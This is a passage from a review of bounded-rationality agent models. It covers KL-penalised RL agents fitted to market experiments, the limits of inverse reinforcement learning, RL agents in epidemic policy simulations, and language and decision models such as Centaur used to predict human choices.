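All the agents share one neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its inputs are what the agent observes, the agent's identity number, its λ and its default, and its output is a probability for each action. During training, the agents draw their values of λ, play the game and receive rewards reduced by their penalties. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, then adjusts the network in small steps, and the process repeats for 500 iterations. Because the network is trained on many values of λ, it learns how behaviour changes with skill and can also act for values that did not come up in training. Skilled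 agents meet unskilled ones throughout training and learn to respond to their mistakes, although no agent observes another's λ.

To find the values that make the model's output match the data, Evans and Ganesh tried seven means for λ from 0 to 10, each with six spreads from zero up to the mean. A wide normal distribution sometimes produces a negative λ, which they replaced with zero. When the spread equals the mean (σ = μ), this happens to about 16% of agents, leaving them with no limit on their processing.

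They split each experiment's data in half, chose the μ and σ that best fit one half, measured the error on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They did this five times, which gave ten out-of-sample tests per experiment.

With varied λ, the trained agents approximate a version of the quantal response equilibrium in which players can have different and mistaken beliefs about one another's skill. Evans and Ganesh say "approximate" because nobody has a general proof that this kind of training converges.

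### Orders, quantities and forecasts

They tested the model on data that other researchers had collected in three kinds of market. In one, a game run by Chen and colleagues, 30 students ordered from a supplier with too little stock.

Another of the markets was the Cournot market, in which firms decide at the same time how much of an identical good to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The data come from experiments that Fouraker and Siegel published in 1963, with 64 students in markets of two firms (duopolies) and 66 in markets of three (triopolies). Each student chose a whole number from 8 to 32. The price was 2.4 minus 0.04 times total output, and a firm's reward was the price times its own quantity.

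If a firm's rivals produce R in total, it earns q(2.4 − 0.04R − 0.04q) by producing q. This is highest where the derivative is zero:

2.4 − 0.04R − 0.08q = 0, so q = 30 − R/2

In equilibrium all firms produce the same quantity. With two firms, R = q, so q = 30 − q/2, which gives 20. With three firms, R = 2q, so q = 30 − q, which gives 15. Each firm earns 16 in the duopoly and 9 in the triopoly.

In the third market, the cobweb market, producers have to forecast the price. The 36 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no contact with one another but saw the actual price after each round. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, one off by 1 earned 1,040, and one off by more than about 2.2 earned nothing. A producer's output rose with its forecast along an S-shaped curve, from almost 0 units to almost 2, and each extra unit lowered the price by two-thirds of a point. If everyone expected a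 high price, they would produce so much that the price would be low. Under rational expectations, everyone forecasts the price at which supply meets demand, and actual prices vary only because of small random shocks.

The table gives the root mean squared errors on the test halves. Standard learning used the same network and algorithm as the bounded model, but without the processing cost.

| Experiment | People | Equilibrium | Error of equilibrium | Error of standard learning | Error of bounded model |
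|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 30 | Order 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Duopoly | 64 | Produce 20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Triopoly | 66 | Produce 15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cobweb | 36 | Forecast the price where supply meets demand | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

### What the bounded model captures

The bounded model had the lowest error in every experiment and succeeded most clearly in the supply game. Standard learning found the equilibrium order of 100, but students most often ordered between 60 and 80. The bounded model followed the overall shape of the students' orders, even though its default favoured no order over any other.

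The agents' mistakes make moderate orders sensible. If rivals sometimes order too little and average about 60 units, a retailer who orders 75 receives the 50 she can sell, and a larger order leaves her with unsold stock. One retailer's errors therefore lower the other's best order, and the population's orders settle below the equilibrium.

In the Cournot markets, the equilibrium quantity was the most common choice but made up no more than about 20% of all choices. The bounded model reproduced the peak and the wide spread around it. Under the choice rule, a mixture of skill levels can produce this pattern. If a duopolist's rival produces 20 on average, she loses 0.04(q − 20)² by producing q instead of 20. An agent with λ = 0.25 chooses 20 about 23% of the time and almost never chooses less than 14 or more than 26. An agent with λ = 4 chooses 20 only 6% of the time and occasionally chooses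 quantities as far away as 8 or 32. In a population with both kinds of agent, the distribution of choices has a sharp peak at 20 and long tails on either side.

In the cobweb markets, the average price was often close to the rational one, but prices varied far more than the random shocks could explain. Economists call this excess volatility and also observe it in many real markets. The bounded model reproduced both the average and the spread of prices. Small forecasting errors can cause excess volatility because the market amplifies them. On the steepest part of the supply curve, a producer who raises her forecast by 0.1 produces about 0.2 units more, which lowers the price by 0.13. If six producers make the same mistake at once, the price falls by 0.8.

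This shows that forecasting errors are enough to produce excess volatility, but not that they caused it in the experiment. People who all project recent price changes into the future will make the same mistake at the same time, whereas independent mistakes partly cancel out. Shared and independent mistakes would therefore produce different sequences of prices. Evans and Ganesh compared only how often each price occurred, and a market that jumps up and down every round can have the same price distribution as one that drifts slowly for twenty rounds.

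### The preference for round numbers

The Cournot data also had peaks that the bounded model missed, at 15 and 25 in the duopolies and at 20 in the triopolies. Evans and Ganesh attribute them to a known bias towards prominent numbers such as 5, 10 and 15. When they gave the agents a default that favoured 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in the duopolies, the model reproduced all the peaks.

They added this default after seeing the data, so they left it out of the main comparison. A modeller can make the default favour whatever people chose, so the better fit is weak evidence for the bias. The public-goods game that Evans and colleagues reanalysed provides better evidence, because contributions there also peaked at multiples of five. A fair test would be to fit the weights on round numbers to those contributions and then use them to predict the Cournot quantities.

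People in a duopoly have a reason to prefer 15, although Evans and Ganesh also argue that expected reward cannot explain the peaks because there is no particular reason for that preference. If both firms produce 15, the price is 1.20 and each earns 18, which is more than the 16 each earns in equilibrium and the most they can earn by producing equal amounts. The peak at 15 may therefore come partly from students who were trying to cooperate. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Fouraker and Siegel found slightly more collusion in duopolies than in triopolies, which fits this explanation.

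Students who chose the larger quantities might have had a different motive, which was to beat their rivals and not just to earn as much as possible. In a duopoly, a student who produces 25 while her rival produces 20 earns 15, which is less than she could have earned, but the rival earns only 12. In a triopoly, a student who produces 20 while her two rivals produce 15 each earns 8, while they earn 6 each.

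The equilibrium quantities, 20 and 15, are also round numbers, so the same bias may partly explain their popularity. An experimenter could separate the explanations by changing the price formula. If the constant were 2.16 instead of 2.4, the duopoly equilibrium would be 18 and the cooperative quantity 13.5. If the peaks stayed at 15, 20 and 25, they would be much better evidence for a preference for round numbers.

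### Weak rivals

The bounded model had two fitted parameters and its rivals had none. The tests on unseen data rule out the possibility that these parameters merely fitted noise. But the equilibrium predicts that every duopolist produces exactly 20. Since people's choices vary, almost any model that spreads out its predictions will have a lower error than the equilibrium does.

Even random choice would probably have done well in the Cournot markets. Suppose the error is the root mean squared difference between the predicted and observed shares of the 25 possible quantities. If 20% of choices are at equilibrium and the others are spread evenly, the equilibrium's error is

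√[(0.8² + 24 × 0.033²) / 25] = 0.16

This matches the reported figure, so Evans and Ganesh probably calculated the error this way. Given the equilibrium's error and the size of its peak, a model that chose each quantity 4% of the time would then have an error between 0.03 and 0.04. The bounded model's errors were 0.04 and 0.03. The Cournot results are therefore strong evidence against the equilibrium, but they provide little evidence about whether processing costs are the right way to model people's departures from it. The supply game is better evidence, because orders were concentrated between 60 and 80, a pattern that random choice would not have reproduced.

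Other researchers have fitted behavioural models to the same kinds of market, but the main comparison includes none of these models. Chen and colleagues fitted a quantal response model to their own supply data and found that it explained the orders better than several alternatives. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* proposes a model in which retailers differ in how many steps ahead they reason. For Cournot markets, *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude* found that a modified quantal response model fitted better than the standard one. In the modified version, the probability that people choose an action depends on how likely it is to be the best reply, not on its average payoff.

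With zero spread, the bounded model approximates one of these rivals, a quantal response equilibrium with a single λ. The best-fitting spread in the calibration was never zero, which suggests that a varied population fits better than a uniform one, but the main table gives no error for the simpler model.

Fitted learning rules, such as experience-weighted attraction, are also missing. Evans and Ganesh took their grouping of the Cournot experiments from Ho, Park and Su (2021). *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* had fitted a model that includes two kinds of learning. In one, the simplest players adjust to what happened in earlier rounds, and in the other, players change how many steps ahead they reason. Only the first kind was significant in the Cournot data. The students were therefore changing their quantities between rounds, and judging a model on the overall distribution of choices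 does not test whether it predicts those changes.

The tests are also easier than some earlier ones because both halves of the data come from the same experiment, and each game has its own μ and σ. Erev and Roth predicted each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. To match that standard, a modeller would have to fit the population in one market and use it in another. This would require putting payoffs on a common scale, since a λ of 5 is large in a game where a duopolist earns about 16 a round and small in one where a good forecast earns 1,300.

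A good match to the distribution also does not show that the model can predict an individual's choices. The fitted spread implies that some students are consistently close to the best choice and others are consistently erratic. But the distribution could have the same sharp peak and long tails if every student concentrated in some rounds and guessed in others. A modeller who needs to know whether the same firms keep losing money would have to follow individual students from round to round to tell these cases apart.

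### The penalty as written

There is also a problem with the formula for the processing cost. Evans and Ganesh charge the agent λπ(a) log[π(a)/q(a)] for each action it takes, which counts π(a) twice once training averages over the actions:

average of π(a) log[π(a)/q(a)] = Σₐ π(a)² log[π(a)/q(a)]

A charge of λ log[π(a)/q(a)] would average to λ times the KL divergence.

The difference can be large when there are many actions. For example, if a duopolist chooses a quantity of 20 a fifth of the time and spreads the rest of her choices evenly over the other 24 quantities, her KL divergence from a uniform default is 0.18, but the average penalty under the formula as written is only 0.06. A value of λ fitted with one formula therefore cannot be used in the other.

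When the default is not uniform, the written formula can also push the agent away from its habit. Suppose the default gives one action a probability of 90% and another 10%. The KL divergence is smallest when the agent keeps to those probabilities, but the average penalty as written is smallest when the agent takes the habitual action only about 78% of the time. An agent that exactly maximised the written formula would therefore approach 78% as λ grew, instead of the 90% that Evans and Ganesh intend.

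The behaviour of their trained agents depends on how the program handled the penalty. Training algorithms commonly treat a penalty as a fixed reward when they update a policy. In that case, the agents would still return to their habit at very high λ, but their choices at moderate λ would differ from the KL-penalised rule. The errors in the table are based on the agents' actual choices, so they remain valid whichever formula the program used. In their later paper, Evans and colleagues write the penalty as the full KL divergence.

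### Weak preferences or poor skill

Even with the right formula and unlimited data, a modeller could not say how skilled the students were without assuming how much they cared about money. Suppose a duopolist whose rival produces 20 earns 16 by producing 20 and 15 by producing 25. At λ = 1, she chooses 20 over 25 with odds of e¹, or 2.7 to 1. If money mattered twice as much to her, the gap in utility would be 2, and at λ = 2 the odds would still be e^(2/2) = e¹. Doubling utility and λ together leaves every choice probability unchanged.

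Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this rule for decisions with later consequences. The choice probabilities depend only on Q(s,a)/σ, where σ corresponds to λ here. Doubling both the rewards and λ also doubles the value of every future state, so the probabilities stay the same, and forward-looking choices do not help to separate the scale of the rewards from λ.

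The spread in λ could be a spread in motivation. Evans and Ganesh assume that all agents want the same thing and differ only in skill, but students who differ in how much they care about the payment would produce the same pattern of choices. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by giving students a calculator, which would help those who find the arithmetic hard but not those who aren't trying. Doubling the payment wouldn't distinguish them, because it would double the gap in utility for everyone under either explanation.

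A third possibility is that the students made no mistakes. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, softmax choices come from people who always pick the best option but have reasons the researcher cannot see, and λ measures how much those reasons vary.

### Any reward can fit

The scale of the utilities is only part of the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do, and researchers have long known that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

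*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem gets worse when people may be irrational. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

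Three descriptions fit the orders of a retailer who orders 70 units. She might want profit and calculate imperfectly, want to order exactly 70 and be perfectly rational, or want to lose money and be very bad at doing so.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Describing a person as wanting to do whatever she does takes hardly any information beyond the policy itself. A realistic description is probably longer because it has to specify her biases in detail. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that she wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way, adds almost nothing to the length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

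The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic descriptions are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. The basic ambiguity does not depend on the assumption or the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann still think that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, combined with enough data, could determine the rest. People often agree about what someone wants and how sensibly that person pursues it, so they must already share such assumptions. Chen and colleagues paid their volunteers, which supports one such assumption, that the retailers wanted profit, though perhaps not only profit.

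### What the modeller imposes

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) makes these assumptions explicit. In its framework, the modeller imposes some factors in the description of a person and learns the rest from behaviour. The result is the closest match to the person among the behaviours that the model can produce. The framework covers an agent with a KL penalty and also allows for biased beliefs. One policy turns observations into beliefs, another turns beliefs into actions, and either can depart from the ideal.

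Evans and Ganesh assumed that the students wanted only profit and had a uniform default, and learned the mean and spread of λ. Their fitted values measure how unskilled the students would have to be to play as they did if they wanted only profit. Someone who fixed λ and learned the utilities instead might conclude from the same Cournot data that some students wanted to cooperate and others wanted to beat their rivals.

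Observing people in more than one situation can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann report that, in Amin and Singh's classification, observing an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments removes all ambiguity about its reward except harmless changes, such as rescaling. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an example with only two agents, which share a quadratic reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently. Under certain conditions, their policies determine the reward up to a constant.

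Both results assume that the modeller knows the agents' planner, which is how they turn rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person can depart from each of the standard models before the modeller draws wrong conclusions about the reward. If the planner is unrestricted, observing more tasks need not help, because the planner can produce a different unexplained policy in each one.

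With a restricted set of planners, a single change in the supplier's stock can test whether profit and limited skill explain retailers' orders better than a liking for certain numbers. If the stock rises from 90 to 120, a retailer who wants profit should learn to order less, while one who likes ordering 70 should keep ordering 70. A modeller could fit μ and σ with a stock of 90, keep them fixed, and predict the orders at 120. This would still leave the scale of λ undetermined.

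## Prediction outside the laboratory and comparison with models trained on human data

### Rules that nobody has lived under

A city planning its first highway toll has no record of how its drivers respond to tolls. Its planner also can't test one the way a laboratory experimenter can change a supplier's stock halfway through a session and watch what the retailers do. She needs agents that react as people would to a rule that doesn't appear in her data.

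Suppose the highway takes 25 minutes, the back road takes 32, and 80% of drivers take the highway. A regression of past choices on travel times can fit these data, but it has no coefficient for a toll. A softmax agent whose utility is minus the travel time in minutes also fits them, because at λ = 5 a seven-minute advantage gives odds of about 4 to 1. If drivers will accept three extra minutes to save a dollar, a $2 toll is equivalent to adding six minutes to the highway trip. The highway's advantage then falls to one minute and its share of drivers to 55%. With less traffic, the highway speeds up and some drivers return, and a simulation with learning agents can show where the shares settle.

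Even a regression that includes every relevant variable can predict poorly, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models*, add that a regression may not capture what causes people's choices. For example, people whose doctors recommend a flu vaccine may get vaccinated more often partly because anxious people see doctors more and are also more inclined to get vaccinated. A campaign to have every doctor recommend the vaccine would then achieve less than the regression predicts.

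A utility-based agent avoids these problems only if its utility function is right. Another planner could attribute the same 80% to habit, using a default that favours the highway 4 to 1 and a processing cost so high that a few minutes hardly matter. Her model fits the past data just as well, but it predicts that the toll will barely change which route drivers take. The exchange rate of three minutes to a dollar also has to come from other evidence, such as what drivers pay to park closer to work.

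### Agents that avoid the flu

Osoba and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, tried replacing hand-written rules with reinforcement learning in two policy simulations.

In the first, 301 agents decide each night whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. Each ordinary agent has two fixed rules for deciding from the last two results, and follows whichever would have done better so far. One learning agent, which saw the last three results, learned to be in the minority every time. But it sometimes failed against newly drawn populations, although their behaviour was just as regular. Training it against many populations did not solve the problem, because three results were not enough to identify the population it was facing. Osoba and colleagues report that it needed to remember six results.

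A toll could cause the same failure. A policy learned only on toll-free roads may be useless once a toll begins. The modeller has to retrain the agent with the toll in place, or train it under many different tolls and let it observe the current one. Retraining also leaves open how fast real drivers would adapt.

The second simulation covers flu seasons among about 10,000 people in a synthetic version of Portland, Oregon. The ordinary agents decide whether to get vaccinated by weighing their own past experience and that of their contacts, with weights that RAND set from survey answers. The learning agents see whether they caught flu the year before and whether a health worker recommended the vaccine, and they earn a reward for every season without flu. Their share of flu-free seasons was a couple of percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agents.

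However, this reward leaves out everything that puts people off, such as the needle, the trip to the clinic and any doubts about the vaccine. If the vaccine works at all, an agent with this reward does best to get vaccinated every year. Osoba and colleagues judged their agents by the reward they earned and did not compare their choices with people's, so the agents are closer to optimal controllers than to stand-ins. The hand-written rules they wanted to improve on had a closer connection to human data. Optimal controllers trained by reinforcement learning do have a natural use in choosing public-health measures, and *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* reviews that use.

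### Agents that decide whether to wear a mask

A later model, whose authors again include Vardavas, gives people more reasons for what they do. Mitsopoulos, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitively-plausible reinforcement learning in epidemiological agent-based simulations*, simulated mask-wearing during a pandemic on a network similar to the one in the flu model. Each agent sees the share of its neighbours who wear masks, M, the share who are infected, I_local, and the share of the whole population that is infected, I_global. Its reward is

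R = −w₁a + w₂(1 − |a − M|) + w₃a(1 − m)[c·I_local + (1 − c)·I_global]

where a is 1 if the agent wears a mask and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is discomfort, the second rewards doing what the neighbours do, and the third rewards protection. The number m is the share of transmission that gets through a mask, and c sets how much local infections count. (The published formula has two minus signs that cancel, which would turn discomfort into a benefit, and a misplaced bracket in the last term. The version here follows the written description.)

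Each agent remembers past situations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It estimates the value of wearing a mask by averaging the remembered rewards for doing so, with more weight on situations like the present one. It then chooses an action by softmax with λ = 0.2, ignores future rewards, and can change its policy once a week. The agents need no separate training phase, so they can adapt as the epidemic unfolds.

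In the main simulation, w₁ and w₂ were 0.5, w₃ was 7.5, and masks blocked 80% of transmission. For an agent whose bracketed infection rate is 5%, wearing a mask is worth 0.1 more than not wearing one if 80% of its neighbours wear masks. An agent that estimates this correctly will wear a mask 62% of the time. If only 20% of its neighbours wear masks, wearing one is worth 0.5 less than not wearing one, and the agent will wear a mask 8% of the time.

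Mask-wearing therefore formed clusters. The number of days an agent wore a mask had a correlation of 0.76 with its neighbours' average. Mitsopoulos and colleagues ran a second simulation in which agents responded only to infections in the whole population. They also set w₂ to zero, which removed the agents' preference for conforming. The correlation in this simulation was 0.09, and the epidemic reached 43.3% of people instead of 36.1%. They attribute the difference to local information, but the clusters could come from local information, conformity or both. A run that changed only c would help to separate the two effects.

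The title's "cognitively-plausible" describes the framework better than these agents. The framework can make old memories fade and recall fail at random, but the researchers switched both features off. They also gave every agent the true rewards for the most extreme situations in advance, so the agents did not have to learn from scratch how unpleasant wearing a mask is.

Mitsopoulos and colleagues did not calibrate the model to real data. They chose a highly infectious disease, very effective masks and short immunity so that several waves would appear quickly. Their only link to observed behaviour is the variation in mask-wearing between places in the United States that faced similar conditions, and many other models could reproduce that variation. *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, an editorial, recommends the result to people who plan health campaigns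 but warns that the effect may not be measurable in a real population.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

A modeller can predict people's choices without specifying a utility function, by training a large network on what people have done. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built such a model, Centaur, from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text and trained the model to predict the 10.7 million choices made by the 60,092 participants. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

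The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Each model predicted every choice from the person's earlier choices and their results. Its error was the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur's error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without Centaur's extra training and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, some of them reinforcement-learning models. Centaur therefore gave people's actual choices a typical probability (geometric mean) of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better in every experiment but one.

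This comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. According to *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually fit such a model to each person separately and test it on that person's later choices. Here, one set of parameters had to predict the choices of people who were not in the training data. Centaur was also tested on new people, but it could infer a person's habits from their earlier choices, while a specialised model used the same learning rate and noise level for everyone.

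Other results are less favourable to specialised models. Centaur had trained on gambling tasks with two options but on none with three. On a three-option task, its error was 0.42, while the specialised model's was 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing. A model with a few readable parameters therefore does not necessarily transfer to a new situation.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

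Suppose someone chooses option A for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses B for the next 45. A rule that she will repeat her previous choice correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But an agent that follows this rule in a simulation will keep choosing A forever.

Namazova and colleagues used this distinction to test Centaur. When the better of two options changed without warning, Centaur predicted the next choices well, but when it made the choices itself and received their outcomes, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The predicted choices came from a simulated learner, so this result is evidence about Centaur's behaviour, not its fit to people. In the Horizon Task, which used human data, Centaur predicted the next choice about as well as a fitted reinforcement-learning model. When it made its own choices, however, it did not show the effect the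 task was designed to measure, which is greater exploration when more choices remain.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone on the Horizon Task and reported success. Its average reward was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and it showed a similar preference for the less familiar option. Both findings can be true, because a model can match people's average reward without changing its behaviour between short and long games. For a policy simulation, that change in behaviour matters more than the average reward.

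In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test, and Namazova and colleagues found that a specialised model beat it both at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) repeated these two contests with newer models. Minitaur is a smaller model trained on the same human data as Centaur. Nox and Jev are decision models, which take a description of a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The table converts their errors into the typical probability they gave to the choices people actually made.

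| Model | Horizon Task | Card sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Task-specific reference | 67% | 43% |
| Minitaur | 66% | 26% |
| Nox | 66% | 21% |
| Jev | 66% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku | 68% | Not tested |

On the Horizon Task, the reference model, a simple reinforcement-learning model fitted to data from only 25 people, did as well as networks with billions of parameters. The test set had six people, so the small differences in performance are weak evidence that one model is better. In Luo and colleagues' much larger data set, neural networks fitted better than a small softmax model, with a pseudo-R² of up to 0.385 against 0.217, where 1 is a perfect fit. In card sorting, Nox was the most accurate of the seven openly available models when it did the task itself, but it predicted people's choices worse than guessing did. All eight models that Hou ran on their own on the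 Horizon Task also responded less than people did to having more choices ahead.

### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

A simulated driver learns about a toll from an announcement. A language model can take the text of that announcement as input, which gives it an advantage over a regression if it uses the information.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks where Centaur had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to choose the same letter every time. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the list of keys each person had pressed, Centaur still predicted better than the specialised models on two of the four. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the data and does not truly understand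 the tasks.

The false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sensible observer who had watched someone ignore an instruction for twenty rounds would also expect her to ignore it in the next. The success with bare lists of keys is less surprising too, because past choices carry a lot of information about later ones. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes networks trained to predict learners' choices among four options. One network typically gave the learners' actual choices a probability of 68% when its input included their rewards and 62% when it didn't.

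Still, the results should worry anyone who wants to use such a model for policy. A network can predict well from habits alone without learning what people want, and habits are least informative on the day a toll begins. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no account of the mechanisms of thought and could have been trained to predict behaviour that no human would show. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also distinguishes between producing human-like output and working within the limits on human learning.

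### Typical answers and varied answers

Language models can also stand in for people without being specially trained to do so. The modeller describes a situation and asks the model what the person would do. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares eight language models with ten decision models. Its main results concern what it calls frontier models, the four decision models that score highest on a general benchmark.

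To see whether a model gives typical answers, they drew one answer from the model and one from a person at random, and counted a win for the model if its answer was more common among people. This measure favours a model that always gives the most common answer over one that reproduces the full range of human answers. If people choose A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that always says A wins 50% of the draws, while a model that matches people exactly wins only 31%. They therefore also measured the distance between the distributions of model and human answers, using KL divergence for answers with no natural order and the Wasserstein distance for numbers and wages.

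The first test used a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked households what they would do if their income were 10% higher or lower than expected. Households chose from seven answers, such as saving all of the extra money. The models answered for 1,000 households, given details such as age, education and income. The frontier decision models had KL divergences from people's answers of between 0.24 and 0.43 bits, compared with 0.66 for choosing answers at random. Every language model had a higher divergence than every frontier decision model, and most were between 1.22 and 2.47 bits, far worse than random. Neither kind of model was consistently better on typical answers.

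In the second test, the models played five games, including the ultimatum and public-goods games. The frontier decision models were closer to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons with language models, but the language models gave more typical answers every time. The best decision model's Wasserstein distance was lower than random choice's by only 2.4% of the answer range, and Jev's was worse than random. The decision models favoured the more common answers more than random choice does, but their main advantage in these games was that they spread their answers out, as with the weak rivals in the laboratory markets.

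The third test used a field experiment by Mas and Pallais (2017), in which applicants for call-centre jobs chose, at varying wages, between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. As the wage gap grew, people and the decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models tended to switch all at once. The distance from the human curve, measured in hourly pay, was $1.14 for the best decision model and $1.55 for the best language model.

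Between 25% and 30% of the applicants seemed not to be paying attention, while the models showed almost no inattention. Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated effect of inattention from all the curves before comparing them. This is reasonable for measuring preferences, but an agent that stands in for people should also reproduce their inattention.

The human curve in this test is itself a softmax rule with an added rate of inattention:

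P(A) = α + (1 − 2α) / (1 + exp(−(bg + c)))

Here g is how much more job A pays per hour, b measures sensitivity to pay, c reflects how much people like A's arrangement, and α is the share who choose the lower-paid job however large the wage gap is. A modeller who has the applicants' choices can therefore fit a stand-in with parameters b, c and α directly, and has little need for a decision model. Decision models are more useful where no such data exist.

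### Copies of particular people

A digital twin is a language model used to simulate one person's answers, based on that person's earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people whose twins were based on their earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

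| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal details | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Random answers already score 0.629, so the twins' accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variance between people. One measure can change without the other. If two people answer 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both is off by 1 each time. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also off by 1 each time, but they put the two people in the right order.

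The twins did not estimate averages very well either. On a typical outcome, their mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human mean. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten real people would estimate the average equally well. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The twins were also too rational. They knew facts that people didn't, and they did not show the attraction and compromise effects that the gambling agent of Chen, Chang and Howes produced through noisy calculation. In one new study, people were more likely to pick an option that was already selected for them, but the twins weren't. The twins did show this effect strongly in a classic experiment of the same kind. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data described the classic experiment. If so, a twin's success on a famous experiment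 is weak evidence of how it will respond to a new policy.

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and neither did twins based on Centaur.

### The same earnings from different trades

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. (This is not the Qian who proposed the rational risk gap.) Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps, and the experimenters paid them what they gained. Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents then played games with the same starting positions.

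A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for each set of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, given the chance that somebody accepts, and rules out values inconsistent with the replies. Qian and colleagues wrote this agent to earn as much as it could and did not fit it to human data.

In games with three colours, people obtained 59% of the greatest possible gain and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, obtained 62%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, up to five for one, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Comparing only the totals would therefore overstate how well GPT-4o stands in for people. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused, but these agents still gained the most, up to 80% of the maximum.

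Trading chips one for one is an odd rule when the chips have different values, but it is easy to follow and looks fair. People also reported no more mental effort with four colours than with two, which suggests they were using a rule of thumb. A utility-based stand-in would probably need a preference for even swaps as well as some noise, but this experiment did not test such a stand-in.

### What each kind of model offers

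A network trained on human choices usually predicts the next choice most accurately when the task is familiar and data are plentiful, although a small fitted model can be as accurate. A language model or decision model can produce an immediate answer to a question nobody has studied, working from a description, but a modeller cannot easily tell when that answer is wrong.

A fitted utility agent has parameters that a planner can read and change. If a new mask is half as uncomfortable, she can halve w₁ in the mask model and see how the predicted behaviour changes. Nobody can find the matching number among Centaur's 70 billion parameters, so she would have to describe the new mask in words and hope that the model's predictions change as people's behaviour would. Being able to change w₁ helps only if it measures discomfort, and Mitsopoulos and colleagues chose its value without estimating it.

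Saxena and colleagues estimate that a simulation with 10,000 agents and 50 periods would take 4.5 to 13.5 hours and cost $3–9 with the cheapest frontier decision model, or take one to four days and cost $400–600 with the larger language models. A shared policy like the one Evans and Ganesh trained needs a few thousand multiplications per decision, so an ordinary computer could make half a million decisions in less than a minute. Most of the work comes earlier, in building the simulator, choosing the rewards and training the agents, and some of it has to be repeated whenever the rules change.

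The approaches can also be combined. Saxena and colleagues suggest training decision models on human choices, as Binz and colleagues did with Llama. A planner could use a large network to find out how predictable people are in a task, then check how much of that predictability a small utility model captures.

### Four levels of validation

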